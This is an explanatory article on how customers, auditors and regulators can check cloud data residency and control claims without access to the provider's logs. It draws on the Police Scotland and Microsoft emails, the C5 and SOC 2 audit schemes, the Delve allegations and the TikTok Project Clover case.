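# How outsiders can check where cloud data is kept and who controls it when the provider's logs stay closed

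## What a residency claim says and why the logs stay closed

Cloud computing means renting storage and computing power from a provider, a company that runs the machines in its own data centres. Customers use the machines over the internet and usually never see them. Many customers, especially governments, want to know which country their data is in, and providers sell promises about it. Data residency means that the provider stores specified data only within a named territory, and also processes it only there if it has promised to. Data localisation is a legal requirement for residency, though a provider can offer residency where no law requires it. Territorial control, a stronger property, means that only people and companies answerable to the territory's law can read the data, run the system or receive an order to hand the data over.

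A verifier is anyone outside the provider who checks a residency claim, whether a customer, a regulator, an audit firm or another state. Most verifiers would like to read the provider's internal logs, which record where it wrote, copied and moved data and who opened it, but providers seldom let them.

### The Scottish police and Microsoft

Emails from both sides of a dispute in Scotland, released under freedom-of-information law, show the problem in detail. Police Scotland and the Scottish Police Authority, the public body that oversees the force and signs its contracts, wanted to use Microsoft's cloud. Part 3 of the UK's Data Protection Act 2018 covers police data, and under section 59 a provider may send that data to another country only if the police body instructs it to make that specific transfer. The police therefore had to know where the data would go.

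The Scottish Police Authority's *FOI 2024/25-006*, a reply published in May 2024, quotes a November 2023 email from Microsoft about Azure, its general hosting platform. Microsoft said it would not store or process customer data outside the "Geo", its word for the territory the customer picks, without the customer's authorisation. It then explained that the customer gives this authorisation by accepting the standard data processing agreement. This removes most of the promised protection. Microsoft added that asking for consent transfer by transfer "would be impossible to operationalise". Computer Weekly's *Microsoft admits no guarantee of sovereignty for UK policing data* reported that the authority's data protection officer told the regulator that a general signature was not the consent the Act requires.

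Microsoft made a firmer promise about data at rest, which is data stored on a disk while no program is working on it. When a customer sets up core Azure services in a Geo, Microsoft commits to keeping their data at rest there. It may copy the data between London and Cardiff, both in the UK Geo, for disaster recovery. Microsoft also offered the Scottish bodies an amendment that would extend the promise to processing, with exceptions. Staff and subcontractors abroad may operate the UK systems remotely, but they may read customer data only with the customer's authorisation. Some services belong to no region, so the customer may be unable to choose where they run, and Microsoft may keep their backups elsewhere. Network paths between data centres sometimes cross borders, although Microsoft encrypts the data it copies along them.

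It is hard to tell how much the amendment changed. Microsoft told Computer Weekly that it had made no contractual commitments "that change how Azure services already run", which suggests firmer wording for an existing practice. When the authority's officer proposed the same wording for all customers, Microsoft replied that no one else had asked. For Microsoft 365, the suite of email, documents and chat that the police wanted next, the Scottish Police Authority had one line to report: Microsoft could not guarantee data sovereignty. (People use that phrase now for residency, now for control, and often for both.)

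As Police Scotland pressed on with Microsoft 365 in late 2024, it asked for a map of where each application sends data and a list of the sub-processors, the subcontractors that handle customers' data, that would serve its account. It also asked for copies of the transfer risk assessments, in which a company weighs what could happen to personal data in the country that receives it. Microsoft's answers appear in emails that the Scottish Police Authority (2025) released in July 2025. Microsoft sent links to public documentation and, by Police Scotland's account, called the data flows in its content delivery network, the servers around the world that hold files close to users, commercially sensitive. In March 2025 Microsoft wrote that its contracts with sub-processors and its risk assessments "are confidential and cannot be disclosed", and that section 59 did not oblige it to disclose them. In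 a separate reply that April, the Scottish Police Authority (2025) gave another reason for the missing list of sub-processors, saying that Microsoft could not produce one for each customer because of the "dynamic nature" of the product.

Section 59 also requires a contract under which the provider gives the customer "all information necessary to demonstrate compliance", and the two sides disagreed about whether that covers a risk assessment. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, did not settle the point in its letter of May 2025. It advised the authority to assume that all sub-processors would handle its data if it could not find out which ones would. The police had asked for the risk assessment itself, but later that month Microsoft offered a new contract clause in which it "confirms that it has completed a transfer risk assessment".

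Computer Weekly's *Microsoft refuses to divulge data flows to Police Scotland* made the exchange widely known in August 2025. Microsoft said it complied with all laws that apply to its products, and the authority said it was not yet using Microsoft 365 in the cloud. According to the same article, police bodies no longer have to assess the suitability of each such transfer or report it to the regulator, under an act of Parliament from June 2025.

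Owen Sayers, an independent security consultant, later found some of the missing information on Microsoft's own public web pages. He concluded that Microsoft's staff and contractors could reach customer data from 105 countries, through 148 sub-processors. The pages to which Microsoft had directed the police suggested up to 34 countries, according to Computer Weekly's *Microsoft hides key data flow information in plain sight*. Microsoft did not contest the figures for access locations, and the authority said that it knew of them. The figures show where access is possible, but finding out whether anyone in a given country ever opened a Scottish file would require the internal logs. The authority sent the regulator a revised assessment in September 2025 and received a reply in October, according to the Scottish Police Authority's *FOI 2025/26-081* (2025).

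### Seven claims in one sentence

The Scottish papers contain at least seven different claims that could be shortened to "the data stays here", and Microsoft gave a different answer to nearly every one.

| Claim | What it would mean | What the Scottish papers show |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | The working copy sits on disks in the territory | Microsoft promises this for listed content, such as mailboxes, stored files and Teams chats |
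| Backups | Every spare copy sits there too | Microsoft may keep backups of some non-regional Azure services elsewhere |
| Processing | Programs work on the data only on machines there | Microsoft offered this for Azure, with exceptions, and could not guarantee it for Microsoft 365 |
| Support access | Nobody abroad reads the data or operates the machines | Support "follows the sun": engineers in different time zones take over from one another |
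| Telemetry | Data that the software generates about its own use and faults stays there | A US analytics firm receives pseudonymous data from Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive |
| Network path | Data in transit never crosses the border | Routes sometimes cross it, with encryption |
| Control | Nobody under foreign law holds the keys or can receive an order for the data | Microsoft, a US company, holds the keys by default |

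Any of these claims can be true while another is false. A witness statement can be stored on a disk in London while an engineer on another continent reads it. The provider has kept its storage promise, but the witness may feel that the promise doesn't address what matters. That promise also covers only listed types of content, and a customer has to notice what the list leaves out. Microsoft requires its staff to work with telemetry logs in which codes or masks replace personal details, but when Police Scotland asked exactly which pseudonymous data the analytics firm would get, Microsoft declined to say.

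The claims also call for different evidence. To show that a copy exists in London, a provider only has to show one disk there that holds it. To show that no copy exists anywhere else, which is called exclusivity, it would have to account for every disk that it and its subcontractors own. Residency promises nearly always include exclusivity. Control depends on who holds the keys and which courts can compel those holders, so measuring a machine's location cannot establish it.

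### What the logs hold and why providers keep them closed

Customers get some logs. An administrator of SharePoint, Microsoft's document store, can see which user changed or deleted which file. The Scottish police were asking about events on Microsoft's side: which data centre received a copy, when the copy moved, and which engineer or subcontractor obtained access, from where and with whose approval. According to Police Scotland's summary, Microsoft's engineers have no permanent access to customer data, need approval for each session, and leave a log entry when they gain access. So there are presumably records relevant to at least part of what the police asked.

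Providers can give several reasons for keeping such records closed, some better than others. One is the confidentiality of other customers. A cloud machine serves many customers at once, so its raw logs mix their entries, and showing them to one customer, such as a police force, might expose another, such as a hospital or a bank. That is a good reason to refuse the raw logs but a weaker one to refuse an extract about the customer who asks. However, an extract lacks an assurance called completeness, because the provider picks the entries and the verifier has to trust that it left nothing out.

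Security is also a serious reason to keep logs closed. Internal logs show machine names, staff accounts, routes and working habits, all of which would help an intruder. The authority's own assessment lists break-ins at Microsoft by Russian and Chinese groups, so the risk is real. But this is mainly a reason not to publish the logs. A few vetted inspectors can read them under a duty of secrecy, and audit schemes depend on this.

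Microsoft's stated reason was commercial confidentiality. A competitor could benefit from knowing how a provider spreads work across its data centres and on what terms it hires subcontractors, so the argument seems fair for the contracts themselves. It seems weak for the list of countries, which Microsoft had already published on its website.

Liability may be another reason to keep the logs closed, though this is an inference, since Microsoft did not mention it. A log entry that shows a forbidden transfer is evidence for a compensation claim. Lucie Audibert, a solicitor, told Computer Weekly that people could bring such a claim against Microsoft itself if it had acted against the police's instructions. Even an honest company's lawyers would hesitate to open the logs, because large logs contain errors and ambiguous entries that look bad in court. Verifiers have less cause to defer to this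 reason than to the others, because the provider fears the discovery the check is meant to make.

The provider may also be unable to answer. A company can log every event and still have no practical way to work out which countries one customer's data was handled in last year. Microsoft's remark about the "dynamic nature" of the product suggests this, and Sayers suspects it too. The Scottish papers do not establish whether Microsoft was unable or unwilling to answer. The result was the same for the police, but the difference matters a lot when designing a check, because opening the logs would help only if the provider was unwilling.

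### Three kinds of provider

How good a check is depends on who is trying to pass it.

A provider can honestly believe a residency claim that is wrong. Somebody sets up a backup in the wrong region, or a subcontractor moves its help desk abroad, and nobody corrects the paperwork. Axon, which supplies Scotland's system for sharing digital evidence, may be an example. According to its own papers, the Scottish Police Authority insisted on seeing Axon's transfer documents and found that one required document was missing and that some contract clauses were unsigned or predated the 2018 Act. Asking for the documents was enough to expose these problems, which could have arisen without anyone lying.

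Other providers are dishonest only when it saves money. Such a provider might keep spare copies where disks are cheap, or staff its support desk where wages are low, while still charging extra for residency. It weighs the savings against the chance and cost of being caught, so a check can succeed by making the deception cost more than it earns.

A provider determined to deceive, perhaps because a government has ordered it to cooperate, will forge logs, rehearse staff for interviews and build a clean system for inspectors to visit. Documents from such a provider are very weak evidence, so a verifier needs checks that depend on something the provider cannot control, such as the speed of light or a key it does not hold.

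Microsoft's refusals fit all three descriptions, and nothing in the Scottish papers shows that it lied.

### Delay, fingerprints, chips and samples

Outsiders can use round-trip time, the time between sending a message to a machine and receiving its reply, to limit how far away the machine could be. Signals in optical fibre cover roughly 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a machine that replies within 4 milliseconds can be at most about 400 kilometres away. A provider can delay a reply to make a machine seem farther away, but it cannot shorten the time the signal needs to travel.

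A commitment is a short fingerprint of a record. Publishing it prevents the provider from later changing the record unnoticed. The fingerprint is computed with a hash function, a public formula that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing one letter of the file produces a different string. If a provider publishes the string for its January log in January and shows the log to a verifier in June, the verifier can recompute the string and compare the two. This test can reveal changes made after the string was published, but it cannot detect an entry that was already false in January.

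Hardware attestation is a statement, signed with a key inside a chip, that identifies the chip and the software it is running. The chip's manufacturer vouches for the key, so the verifier relies on the manufacturer instead of the provider. The statement alone does not establish where the chip is.

Verifiers can rarely check every record, so they also need to know how far a sample will take them. Suppose a fraction *p* of the records has some fault, such as storage in the wrong country, and the verifier checks *k* records at random. Each check misses the fault with probability 1 − *p*, and all *k* miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of finding at least one faulty record is therefore

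1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If 0.1% of records are faulty, the chance that 3,200 checks all miss the fault is 0.999^3,200, or about 4%, so the verifier has about a 96% chance of finding it. The formula does not include the total number of records, so 3,200 checks work as well for a billion records as for a million. The chance of finding a fault falls to about 27% if 0.01% of records are faulty, and to about 0.3% if only one file in a million is misplaced. Sampling is therefore useful for finding recurring faults, but it will probably miss a single file that someone deliberately sent abroad.

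The formula assumes that the verifier draws from a complete list, that the provider cannot predict the draw, and that checking a faulty item always reveals the fault. If checks reveal only half of the faults, the 96% falls to about 80%.

Against a provider that cheats only for money, the penalty can matter more than the size of the sample. If moving all the records abroad would save £2 million and discovery would cost £3 million, moving a fraction *p* of them saves £2*p* million. Even a single random check finds the fault with probability *p*, so the expected penalty is at least £3*p* million, and cheating loses money on average at any scale. If the saving were £3 million and the penalty £2 million, moving everything would be profitable even though discovery would be certain. A provider determined to deceive can evade these checks by keeping a proper copy of every record in the territory,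 answering each check from that copy, and holding a second set abroad. It then passes every check, however large *k* is.

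## Audit reports: one firm sees the records, others see its opinion

A provider that refuses to show customers its internal logs may still show some of them to an audit firm, which then signs an opinion that customers can read. Accountants call this an attestation engagement, which is unrelated to hardware attestation by a chip. The opinion is better evidence than the provider's own claims, but customers must also trust the audit firm, which the provider usually picks.

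### How the audit runs

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) publishes a catalogue of cloud security criteria called C5. The 2020 edition, *Kriterienkatalog Cloud Computing C5:2020*, describes the whole audit procedure, and other audits of this type work in much the same way.

The provider's management starts by writing a system description. It covers the services, the machines and software behind them, the subcontractors, and the places where those subcontractors process and store data. It also lists the provider's controls, which are measures that make an unwanted event less likely or reveal it afterwards. Management signs a statement that the description is accurate and the controls are adequate, and the auditor then looks for material errors in that statement. (A provider with thin documentation can choose a direct audit, in which the auditor pieces the description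 together from interviews and records.)

For a Type 1 report, the auditor judges whether the controls are well designed and in place on a single date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they worked throughout a period, often six or twelve months. BSI considers only Type 2 reports informative enough to rely on. It accepts a Type 1 report for a service's first audit but advises against getting two Type 1 reports in a row.

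Suppose a provider requires two engineers to approve any change to which countries a storage system may place copies in. The auditor asks for a list of the year's changes and checks perhaps 25 of them for both approvals. The list comes from the provider's own ticket system, so the auditor also has to consider whether it is complete. Auditors commonly watch an employee run the query that produces it. This makes it hard to edit the list before the auditor sees it, but it won't reveal a change that somebody made without opening a ticket.

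If one of the 25 changes lacks an approval, the auditor asks management why and looks for another control that would have caught the problem. If that second control was good enough, the auditor can still give a clean opinion. Under C5, the report has to show the deviation either way. The provider must also state whether it had noticed the fault itself and when it expects to fix it, but the auditor does not check these statements.

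The report contains the auditor's opinion, management's statement, the system description, and a list of the controls with the tests the auditor ran and their results. It may also include further information from the provider, which the opinion does not cover. A careful reader can learn a lot from this but doesn't get the evidence, such as the approvals the auditor inspected, the list they were drawn from, or any log entry about the reader's own data. If the auditor reports inspecting a sample of changes and finding no exceptions, the reader can't repeat the test.

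The description also does not have to answer every customer's question. BSI forbids providers to omit or distort information relevant to the criteria, but it aims for a level of detail that suits customers in general. A police force that needs to know about specific transfers, as in Scotland, might not find that information even in a good report.

Providers usually restrict these reports to customers and serious prospects who agree to keep them confidential. The public sees a badge or a short notice, such as *BSI C5 Attestation Type 1* (2026) from the German hosting company centron. The notice gives the audit firm, the report date, the audit standard and the verdict, which was favourable without reservations, but readers can't use it to work out where a given file is stored.

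### What the standards require about location

SOC 2, the best-known scheme in North America, comes from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), and only a licensed accountant can sign the report. KPMG's *Beyond compliance* lists SOC 2's subject areas as security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, which leaves out location. The auditor tests the provider's controls against its commitments to customers, so the audit covers data residency if the provider lists it as a commitment and has controls for it. Otherwise, a SOC 2 Type II report can find no problems and contain no information about which countries the data is kept in.

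ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for how an organisation identifies security risks, assigns responsibility for them and reviews the results. A certification body audits the organisation and issues a certificate, which typically states the scope in a few lines and includes no test results. The companion standard ISO/IEC 27018 gives guidance on personal data in public clouds. Under that guidance, the provider should specify and document the countries in which it might store the data. A provider could do so with a truthful list of forty countries, which would not show where a particular customer's data is kept.

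C5 requires more than SOC 2 and ISO 27001, as *C5 Cloud Security Attestation*, a guide by the consultancy 27kay, also says. Under the 2020 edition, the provider has to state which courts have jurisdiction over it and where it and its subcontractors process, store and back up customers' data. Customers must be able to choose the location of processing, storage and backups from the options in their contract, and the technical design of the cloud must make this possible. The provider also has to explain how it handles government requests for data, including whether it can decrypt what customers have encrypted. These requirements cover storage, backups and processing from the list of seven claims, and part of control.

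BSI published a new edition of C5 on 7 April 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Office for Information Security published Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue (C5):2026* (2026), it has 168 criteria and applies to audits that start on or after 1 June 2027. Until then providers can keep using the old edition, as centron did in June 2026. heise online's *BSI criteria catalog for cloud computing C5 requires more* reported that, under the new edition, providers and their parent companies have to disclose which law they are subject to and where customer data is. The new edition also defines "location", which matters because the Scottish papers gave "the data stays here" many meanings.

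The changes for subcontractors may matter more in practice. According to the summary in KolTEQ's *Is Kubernetes ready for BSI C5:2026?* (2026), a provider must keep a directory of the companies it relies on, tell customers about any subcontractors that process data, and document all data flows. Police Scotland asked Microsoft for roughly this information and did not receive it.

C5 is binding only where other rules make it so. German law has required a C5 Type 2 report for cloud services in health care since July 2025 (Rödl & Partner, 2025). In its instructions for public bodies, BSI goes further than the catalogue and tells each body to specify in its contract every location where official data will be processed, so that processing data at an undisclosed site is a breach of contract.

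### A control that worked and data that moved

All these schemes mainly test controls, and a control can work while data ends up in the wrong place. Suppose the auditor checks 25 changes under the two-approval rule and finds all 50 approvals. In the same year, an engineer could still copy a customer's database to a test machine abroad, using a tool that bypasses the list of permitted countries. Conversely, if an engineer forgets the second approval for a change that keeps everything in Frankfurt, the auditor reports a deviation although no data moved.

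There is still a decent case for testing controls. If a well-designed control worked all year, that is some evidence that every customer's data is where the provider says it is, including data nobody inspected. Inspecting a disk covers only that disk at that moment. The argument is strongest for an honest provider that makes mistakes, and it weakens as the provider's motive to bypass its own controls grows.

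To test where the data actually was, an auditor would need a record of every movement. *Monitoring Personal Data Transfers in the Cloud*, by Santana de Oliveira, Sendor and colleagues, describes a system designed to produce one and a trial of it on OpenStack, free software for running a cloud. Each entry records who acted, what they did to which data, when, and where. Tracking the data is difficult because a cloud has layers. A shopper's record in a supermarket's app is also a row in a database, which sits on a virtual disk, which sits on a physical machine, and the people who move the virtual disk may not know whose data is on it. The system therefore has a monitor at each layer and gives each data set an identifier that the monitors can follow. A separate service then compares the combined record with the permitted locations.

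Santana de Oliveira and colleagues assume a cooperative provider that wants to demonstrate compliance and handles customers' data only through the standard commands that the monitors watch. They concede that data can be copied in many other ways and that providers may not accept this restriction. The system also relies on the company that runs each server to state its physical location, ideally in the contract. An auditor using the system could catch a backup that an honest provider had set up in the wrong region, but would miss a disk that someone copied without using the monitored commands.

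BSI seems to think that direct records of location are feasible. In a note to its 2020 criterion on location, it suggests, but does not require, that providers could collect the location of data continuously and automatically and show it to customers on a dashboard. In April 2026 BSI published C3A, a separate catalogue about how much control customers keep over a cloud service. According to the summary in arc42's *C3A*, customers must be able to check where the provider stores and processes data, and the catalogue treats customer data, account data, derived data and the provider's own data separately. The last distinction is useful because promises about "customer data" tend to leave out telemetry. A dashboard is still the provider's own statement, so somebody has to compare it with the machines.

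A backup stored in the wrong country could also go unmentioned in a Type 2 report. In the 2020 edition, BSI requires the provider to describe significant incidents that broke its availability promises, let unauthorised outsiders reach customers' data, or damaged the data. A misplaced backup needn't do any of these. BSI adds that an incident typically counts as significant when it affected several customers and the provider informed them or the public. The general ban on omitting relevant information might still oblige the provider to mention the backup, but a report that lists no incidents doesn't prove that no data moved.

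### Coalfire's review of Google Workspace

One recent audit does address residency directly. The data regions feature in Google Workspace, Google's suite of email, documents and calendars, lets a customer's administrator assign data to a region. Google announced in *Download the third-party attestation for data regions* (30 March 2026) that administrators could download an independent review of the feature by Coalfire, an American security assessment firm. The review is for customers of Assured Controls, a paid add-on for organisations with strict compliance needs.

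This fills a gap that general audits leave. Google holds ISO 27001 and 27018 certificates and undergoes SOC audits, but its configuration guide lists data regions separately, as a feature that helps customers meet regulatory requirements. A customer with only the certificates would have had little evidence about the feature.

The announcement gives little detail about scope. Google describes the document as an independent perspective on how it has implemented its residency controls for storage and processing. It also tells customers that the review gives them confidence that their data is stored and processed in a Google data centre in the assigned region. This second claim is stronger because it assumes that nothing bypassed the controls, and the announcement describes no test of that. Nor does it mention access by support staff abroad.

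Google's description gives almost no detail on the review's method or limits, with no audit standard, period, sample size or exceptions. Coalfire has been more specific about other work for Google. Its *Attestation of Audit of Google’s Compliance with the CJIS Security Policy* (2024), a public letter about US rules for criminal justice data, gives the exact version of the policy and the dates of the assessment, 27 February to 22 March 2024. An administrator who downloads the data regions review should look for the same details. They should also check whether Coalfire examined records of where data was or only the settings that are supposed to keep it there, because "independent review" could describe either.

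Coalfire regularly works for Google. Its *Google Services and Workspace FedRAMP Rev 5 Attestation* (2026) records that it also assessed Google against the US government's cloud security baseline. This is ordinary in the industry and isn't evidence of bias, but it does mean that Coalfire had other Google business to lose.

### Audits that a state demands

A state that wants stronger evidence can make the audit compulsory and punish failure, as India has done for payments. In April 2018 the Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, ordered payment companies to store all data about the payments they handle only in India, except for the foreign part of international transactions. Each company had to send the central bank a system audit report, approved by its own board, by the end of the year. The company hired the auditor, but had to choose from a list kept by CERT-In, the government's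 cybersecurity response agency.

In June 2019 the central bank clarified that companies could process payments abroad if they deleted the foreign copy and brought the data back within one business day or 24 hours, whichever came first. An auditor can inspect a database in Mumbai, but confirming a deletion abroad is harder. The auditor has to examine the foreign systems and backups, and can't inspect a copy that the company doesn't disclose.

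In 2021 the central bank found that American Express and Diners Club had not complied and barred them from signing up new domestic customers from 1 May. It imposed the same ban on Mastercard from 22 July. Existing cardholders could keep using their cards. Mastercard said it had hired Deloitte that spring for a supplementary audit and had delivered the report on 20 July, six days after the central bank announced the ban. The restrictions ended in November 2021 for Diners Club, June 2022 for Mastercard and August 2022 for American Express. Nearly eleven months without new customers in a market of that size is a serious penalty even for Mastercard, and probably a better deterrent than a modest fine. The central bank did not publish the audit reports, so outsiders cannot tell whether the auditors had found the faults.

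The US Justice Department's bulk-data rule, in force since April 2025, concerns access more than storage. It restricts deals that would give China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or companies and people tied to them, access to large collections of Americans' sensitive data, such as genomes, health records and precise locations. A database stored in Virginia can fall under the rule if an engineer at a Chinese-owned contractor can log in. Some deals, including many with vendors and employees, are allowed if the American company meets security requirements from the government's cybersecurity agency. Since October 2025, a company has needed an independent audit for each calendar year in which it makes such deals.

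Here too the company appoints the auditor. The department first proposed to require an outside firm but dropped the idea, so the company may use an internal auditor who is sufficiently independent. No auditor may have ties to the six countries. The auditor examines the restricted deals and the company's compliance programme, records and security measures, and must report any weaknesses and any failures of the security measures. The report goes to the company, which must keep it for ten years and give it to the department on request. An unfavourable audit carries no automatic penalty, but violating the rule can cost several hundred thousand dollars or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater, and a wilful violation can lead to prison. A company may therefore be paying for a report that contains evidence against it, which seems a good reason to prefer an auditor who writes vaguely.

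India's central bank receives the reports automatically, while the Justice Department has to ask for them. Neither assigns a specific auditor to a company, and regulators rarely do. TikTok also hired its own monitor, the British security firm NCC Group, for its European data.

### Scope, subcontractors and who pays

Even an honest, competent audit can leave out what a customer cares about, because the provider sets its scope. In SOC 2, the provider decides which services the report covers and which subjects it includes beyond security. In C5, the provider can declare a criterion inapplicable, although the auditor has to judge whether that is right. A report may therefore cover a provider's storage service but omit the translation service that a customer's data also passes through.

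Subcontractors are a larger gap. BSI describes two ways to treat them, and the provider may choose either. With the inclusive method, the auditor tests the subcontractor's controls along with the provider's. With the carve-out method, the report describes what the subcontractor does but leaves out its controls, and the auditor tests only how the provider supervises it. Inclusive audits need each subcontractor's cooperation, so a provider with 148 sub-processors, Sayers's count for Microsoft, has reason to carve most of them out. The customer can ask each subcontractor for its own report, but that report may carve out the next company in the chain. Under the 2026 edition, auditors will have to give more detail on how subcontractors are involved, according to KPMG's *Minimum requirements for security of cloud services*, which should at least make the gaps easier to see.

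The provider also hires and pays the auditor, and BSI states that the auditor's duty is to the provider, not to its customers. BSI's *C5 introduction* adds that the agency takes no part in selecting auditors and does not check their reports. In France's SecNumCloud scheme, by contrast, a state agency makes the final decision. Auditors do have independence rules to follow and reputations to protect, so whether payment corrupts their work is an empirical question.

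The best evidence on auditor independence comes from a two-year pollution experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Factories there normally chose and paid the firms that measured their emissions, and these auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true emissions were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors by lot, paid them from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. Auditors working under these rules reported far more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. The effect could be smaller for cloud auditors, which are mostly larger firms with more to lose. The experiment also changed several things at once, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the payment alone. Still,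 no cloud scheme described here uses any of the three remedies.

Compliance seals have failed before. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission charged TRUSTe, a company that sold privacy seals to websites, with failing in more than 1,000 cases between 2006 and 2013 to carry out the annual reviews it advertised. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle.

A newer case concerns SOC 2 itself. The start-up Delve promised to use AI to get companies through compliance audits in days, and told a reporter in January 2026 that it had over 1,000 customers, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. In March, the anonymous writer DeepDelver (2026) alleged in *Delve* that the company fabricated evidence and wrote the auditors' conclusions for audit firms that signed whatever they received. Delve denied generating reports, according to Development Corporate.

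These are allegations, and some of the evidence is stronger than the rest. According to Development Corporate, 99.8% of 494 SOC 2 reports contained identical text. Auditors routinely reuse standard wording, so this alone proves little, but the shared text reportedly included the same grammatical errors and nonsensical sentences, which suggests that nobody read the reports closely before signing them. Cyber Matters' *The Delve Reckoning* emphasizes that all 259 Type II reports claimed zero security incidents, and puts the odds of this at roughly those of winning a lottery. The odds depend on what counts as an incident. If each company had a 2% chance of an incident serious enough to report, all 259 reports would be clean about 0.5% of the time. If the chance were 0.5% each, that would happen about 27% of the time, which is unremarkable for a group of young companies.

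A customer reading such a report would have had trouble spotting the problem, since a fabricated test result looks the same on the page as a real one. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warned that companies that relied on flawed certifications may be liable for them.

The profession's main reply is that its rules already forbid this. Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* points out that an accountant has to sign a SOC 2 report under professional standards, and that the report is meant to give the same level of assurance as an audit of a company's finances. In *Fraudulent GRC Allegations*, Shnider (2026), who runs assessment services at Coalfire, similarly said that conclusions written before the client had even filled in its company description violated the AICPA's independence requirements. Both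 are surely right about the rules, but customers want to know how often firms break them and who would notice.

The profession relies on peer review for that. US accounting firms must have another firm review a selection of their work, normally every three years. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes new guidance for reviewers on firms that perform many SOC 2 audits. Peer review is the closest thing SOC 2 has to the repeated measurements in Gujarat, but the audit firm ordinarily chooses and pays its own reviewer.

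## The TikTok case: a regulator makes the company prove its claim

Besides reading an auditor's opinion, a regulator can require a company to prove its claim and punish it if the proof falls short. Ireland's Data Protection Commission did this in April 2025, when it fined TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese group ByteDance, €530 million over its handling of European users' data. The regulator did not have to work out from TikTok's logs who in China had opened which file. But it did not find out that some of the data was stored in China until TikTok told it.

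### The duty to demonstrate

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs personal data in the European Economic Area, which consists of the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein. A company may send such data to a country outside the area if the European Commission has decided that the country protects it adequately. The Commission has made no such decision for China, so companies sending data there often rely on standard contractual clauses, which are ready-made terms in which the recipient promises to protect the data.

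A contract does not bind the recipient's government, a problem the EU's Court of Justice addressed in its 2020 Schrems II judgment. According to the summary by Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2025), a company that relies on the clauses must "verify, guarantee and demonstrate" that the data will have protection essentially equivalent to the EU's, with extra safeguards if necessary. If the company cannot guarantee that level, it must stop the transfer. No regulator approves these transfers in advance, so the company must do the checking itself, and the GDPR's accountability rules require it to be able to show that it complied.

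This leaves the regulator with much less to find out. It can show a breach of the duty by finding gaps in the company's own assessment, whereas showing that Chinese officials had obtained a European user's data would require records from ByteDance's systems in China, and perhaps from the Chinese state. If the assessment does not establish that the protection was equivalent, the transfers were unlawful, whether or not anyone misused the data.

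The duty covers remote access as well as storage. In its full decision on TikTok, the Data Protection Commission (2025) treats remote access from another country as a transfer, even if the data only appears on a screen. In this it follows the European Data Protection Board, the joint body of Europe's national regulators.

### TikTok's argument about Chinese law

The regulator opened its inquiry in September 2021. TikTok had already told the regulator that some staff in China used European users' data for software engineering and maintenance. TikTok said that it stored this data in Virginia and Singapore, and none of it in China. Over the next three years, TikTok gave the regulator five versions of its transfer assessment, the kind of document that Police Scotland requested from Microsoft but did not get.

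TikTok conceded in these assessments that parts of Chinese law, including the National Intelligence Law and the Counter-Espionage Law, fell short of European standards. It argued that those laws did not apply to the data because Chinese authorities cannot lawfully compel anyone in China to hand over data stored elsewhere. TikTok called storage outside China an "overarching and important fact" and cited two dictionaries to argue that viewing data remotely is not the same as storing it.

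The regulator accepted for the purposes of its decision that the data was stored outside China, but pointed out that remote access still puts it temporarily on computers in China. TikTok agreed that this counted as processing in China. The company therefore needed to assess how Chinese law and practice applied to the data while staff there were using it, and the regulator found that it had not done so adequately. Without an adequate assessment, TikTok could not choose suitable safeguards or show that its existing ones were enough.

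The regulator did not have to disprove TikTok's theory of Chinese law, which may be correct. If nobody can tell whether the data was safe, it seems fairer for the company to bear the consequences than for its users to do so, because the company chose to give staff in China access and knows far more about its own systems than any regulator does.

A company can breach the duty without harming anyone. TikTok (2025) responded to the decision by saying it had never received a request from the Chinese authorities for European user data and had never given them any. It added that the regulator had noted this in its report. But the regulator recorded what TikTok had told it, and outsiders have no obvious way to check whether such a request was ever made.

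€45 million of the €530 million fine was for a fault that anyone could have found by reading TikTok's privacy policy online. The October 2021 policy did not name China as a destination for data or explain that staff there could open data stored in Singapore and the United States. TikTok corrected both omissions in December 2022.

### Project Clover and NCC Group

During the inquiry, TikTok began Project Clover, a programme to keep European users' data in a separate environment with tighter access controls. TikTok plans to spend more than €12 billion on it over ten years. By default, European data goes to what TikTok calls the European enclave, which has servers in Ireland, Norway and the United States. Software gateways control which employees can get which data, and are meant to keep staff in China away from restricted data such as email and IP addresses. Other data may still leave the enclave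 after TikTok has pseudonymised it, which means replacing details that identify a person, or combined it with other people's data, so some European data could still reach China.

A year into NCC Group's work as its outside monitor, TikTok said in a post that the security firm had reviewed the rules for each data set, inspected the gateways' code and visited the American and Irish data centres. TikTok said the firm had also begun to monitor data flows across the gateways and would soon do so continuously. It reported that NCC Group had found no critical vulnerabilities and encountered no incidents in that period.

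This gives much more direct evidence than an ordinary audit report, since NCC Group can watch traffic instead of testing a sample of approvals. But monitoring at a gateway covers only the traffic that passes through it. If an old system or a misconfigured database sends data by another route, the traffic at the gateway will look normal.

### What NCC Group could see from a phone

NCC Group also tested the TikTok app from outside. Its *Project Clover Data Collection Assessment Executive Summary* (13 February 2025) describes how staff in Spain created European accounts, used the Android, iOS and web versions of TikTok, and recorded what each version sent and where. They did some of the location tests in the UK.

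The main tool was an intercepting proxy, a program that sits between the app and the internet. The tester sets a phone to send its traffic to the proxy and to trust the proxy as if it were TikTok's server. The proxy decrypts each message, keeps a copy, re-encrypts it and forwards it to the real server. The tester can then read the contents and note the endpoint, the server the message was going to.

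NCC Group could read most of the data this way, but it relied on TikTok to decrypt some of it and said it was working on a way to avoid this. Relying on TikTok weakens the findings about what the app collects, because TikTok could in principle have supplied false contents. It has less effect on the findings about where the app sends data, because the network address on a message has to be readable for the message to arrive, so NCC Group could record it without TikTok's help.

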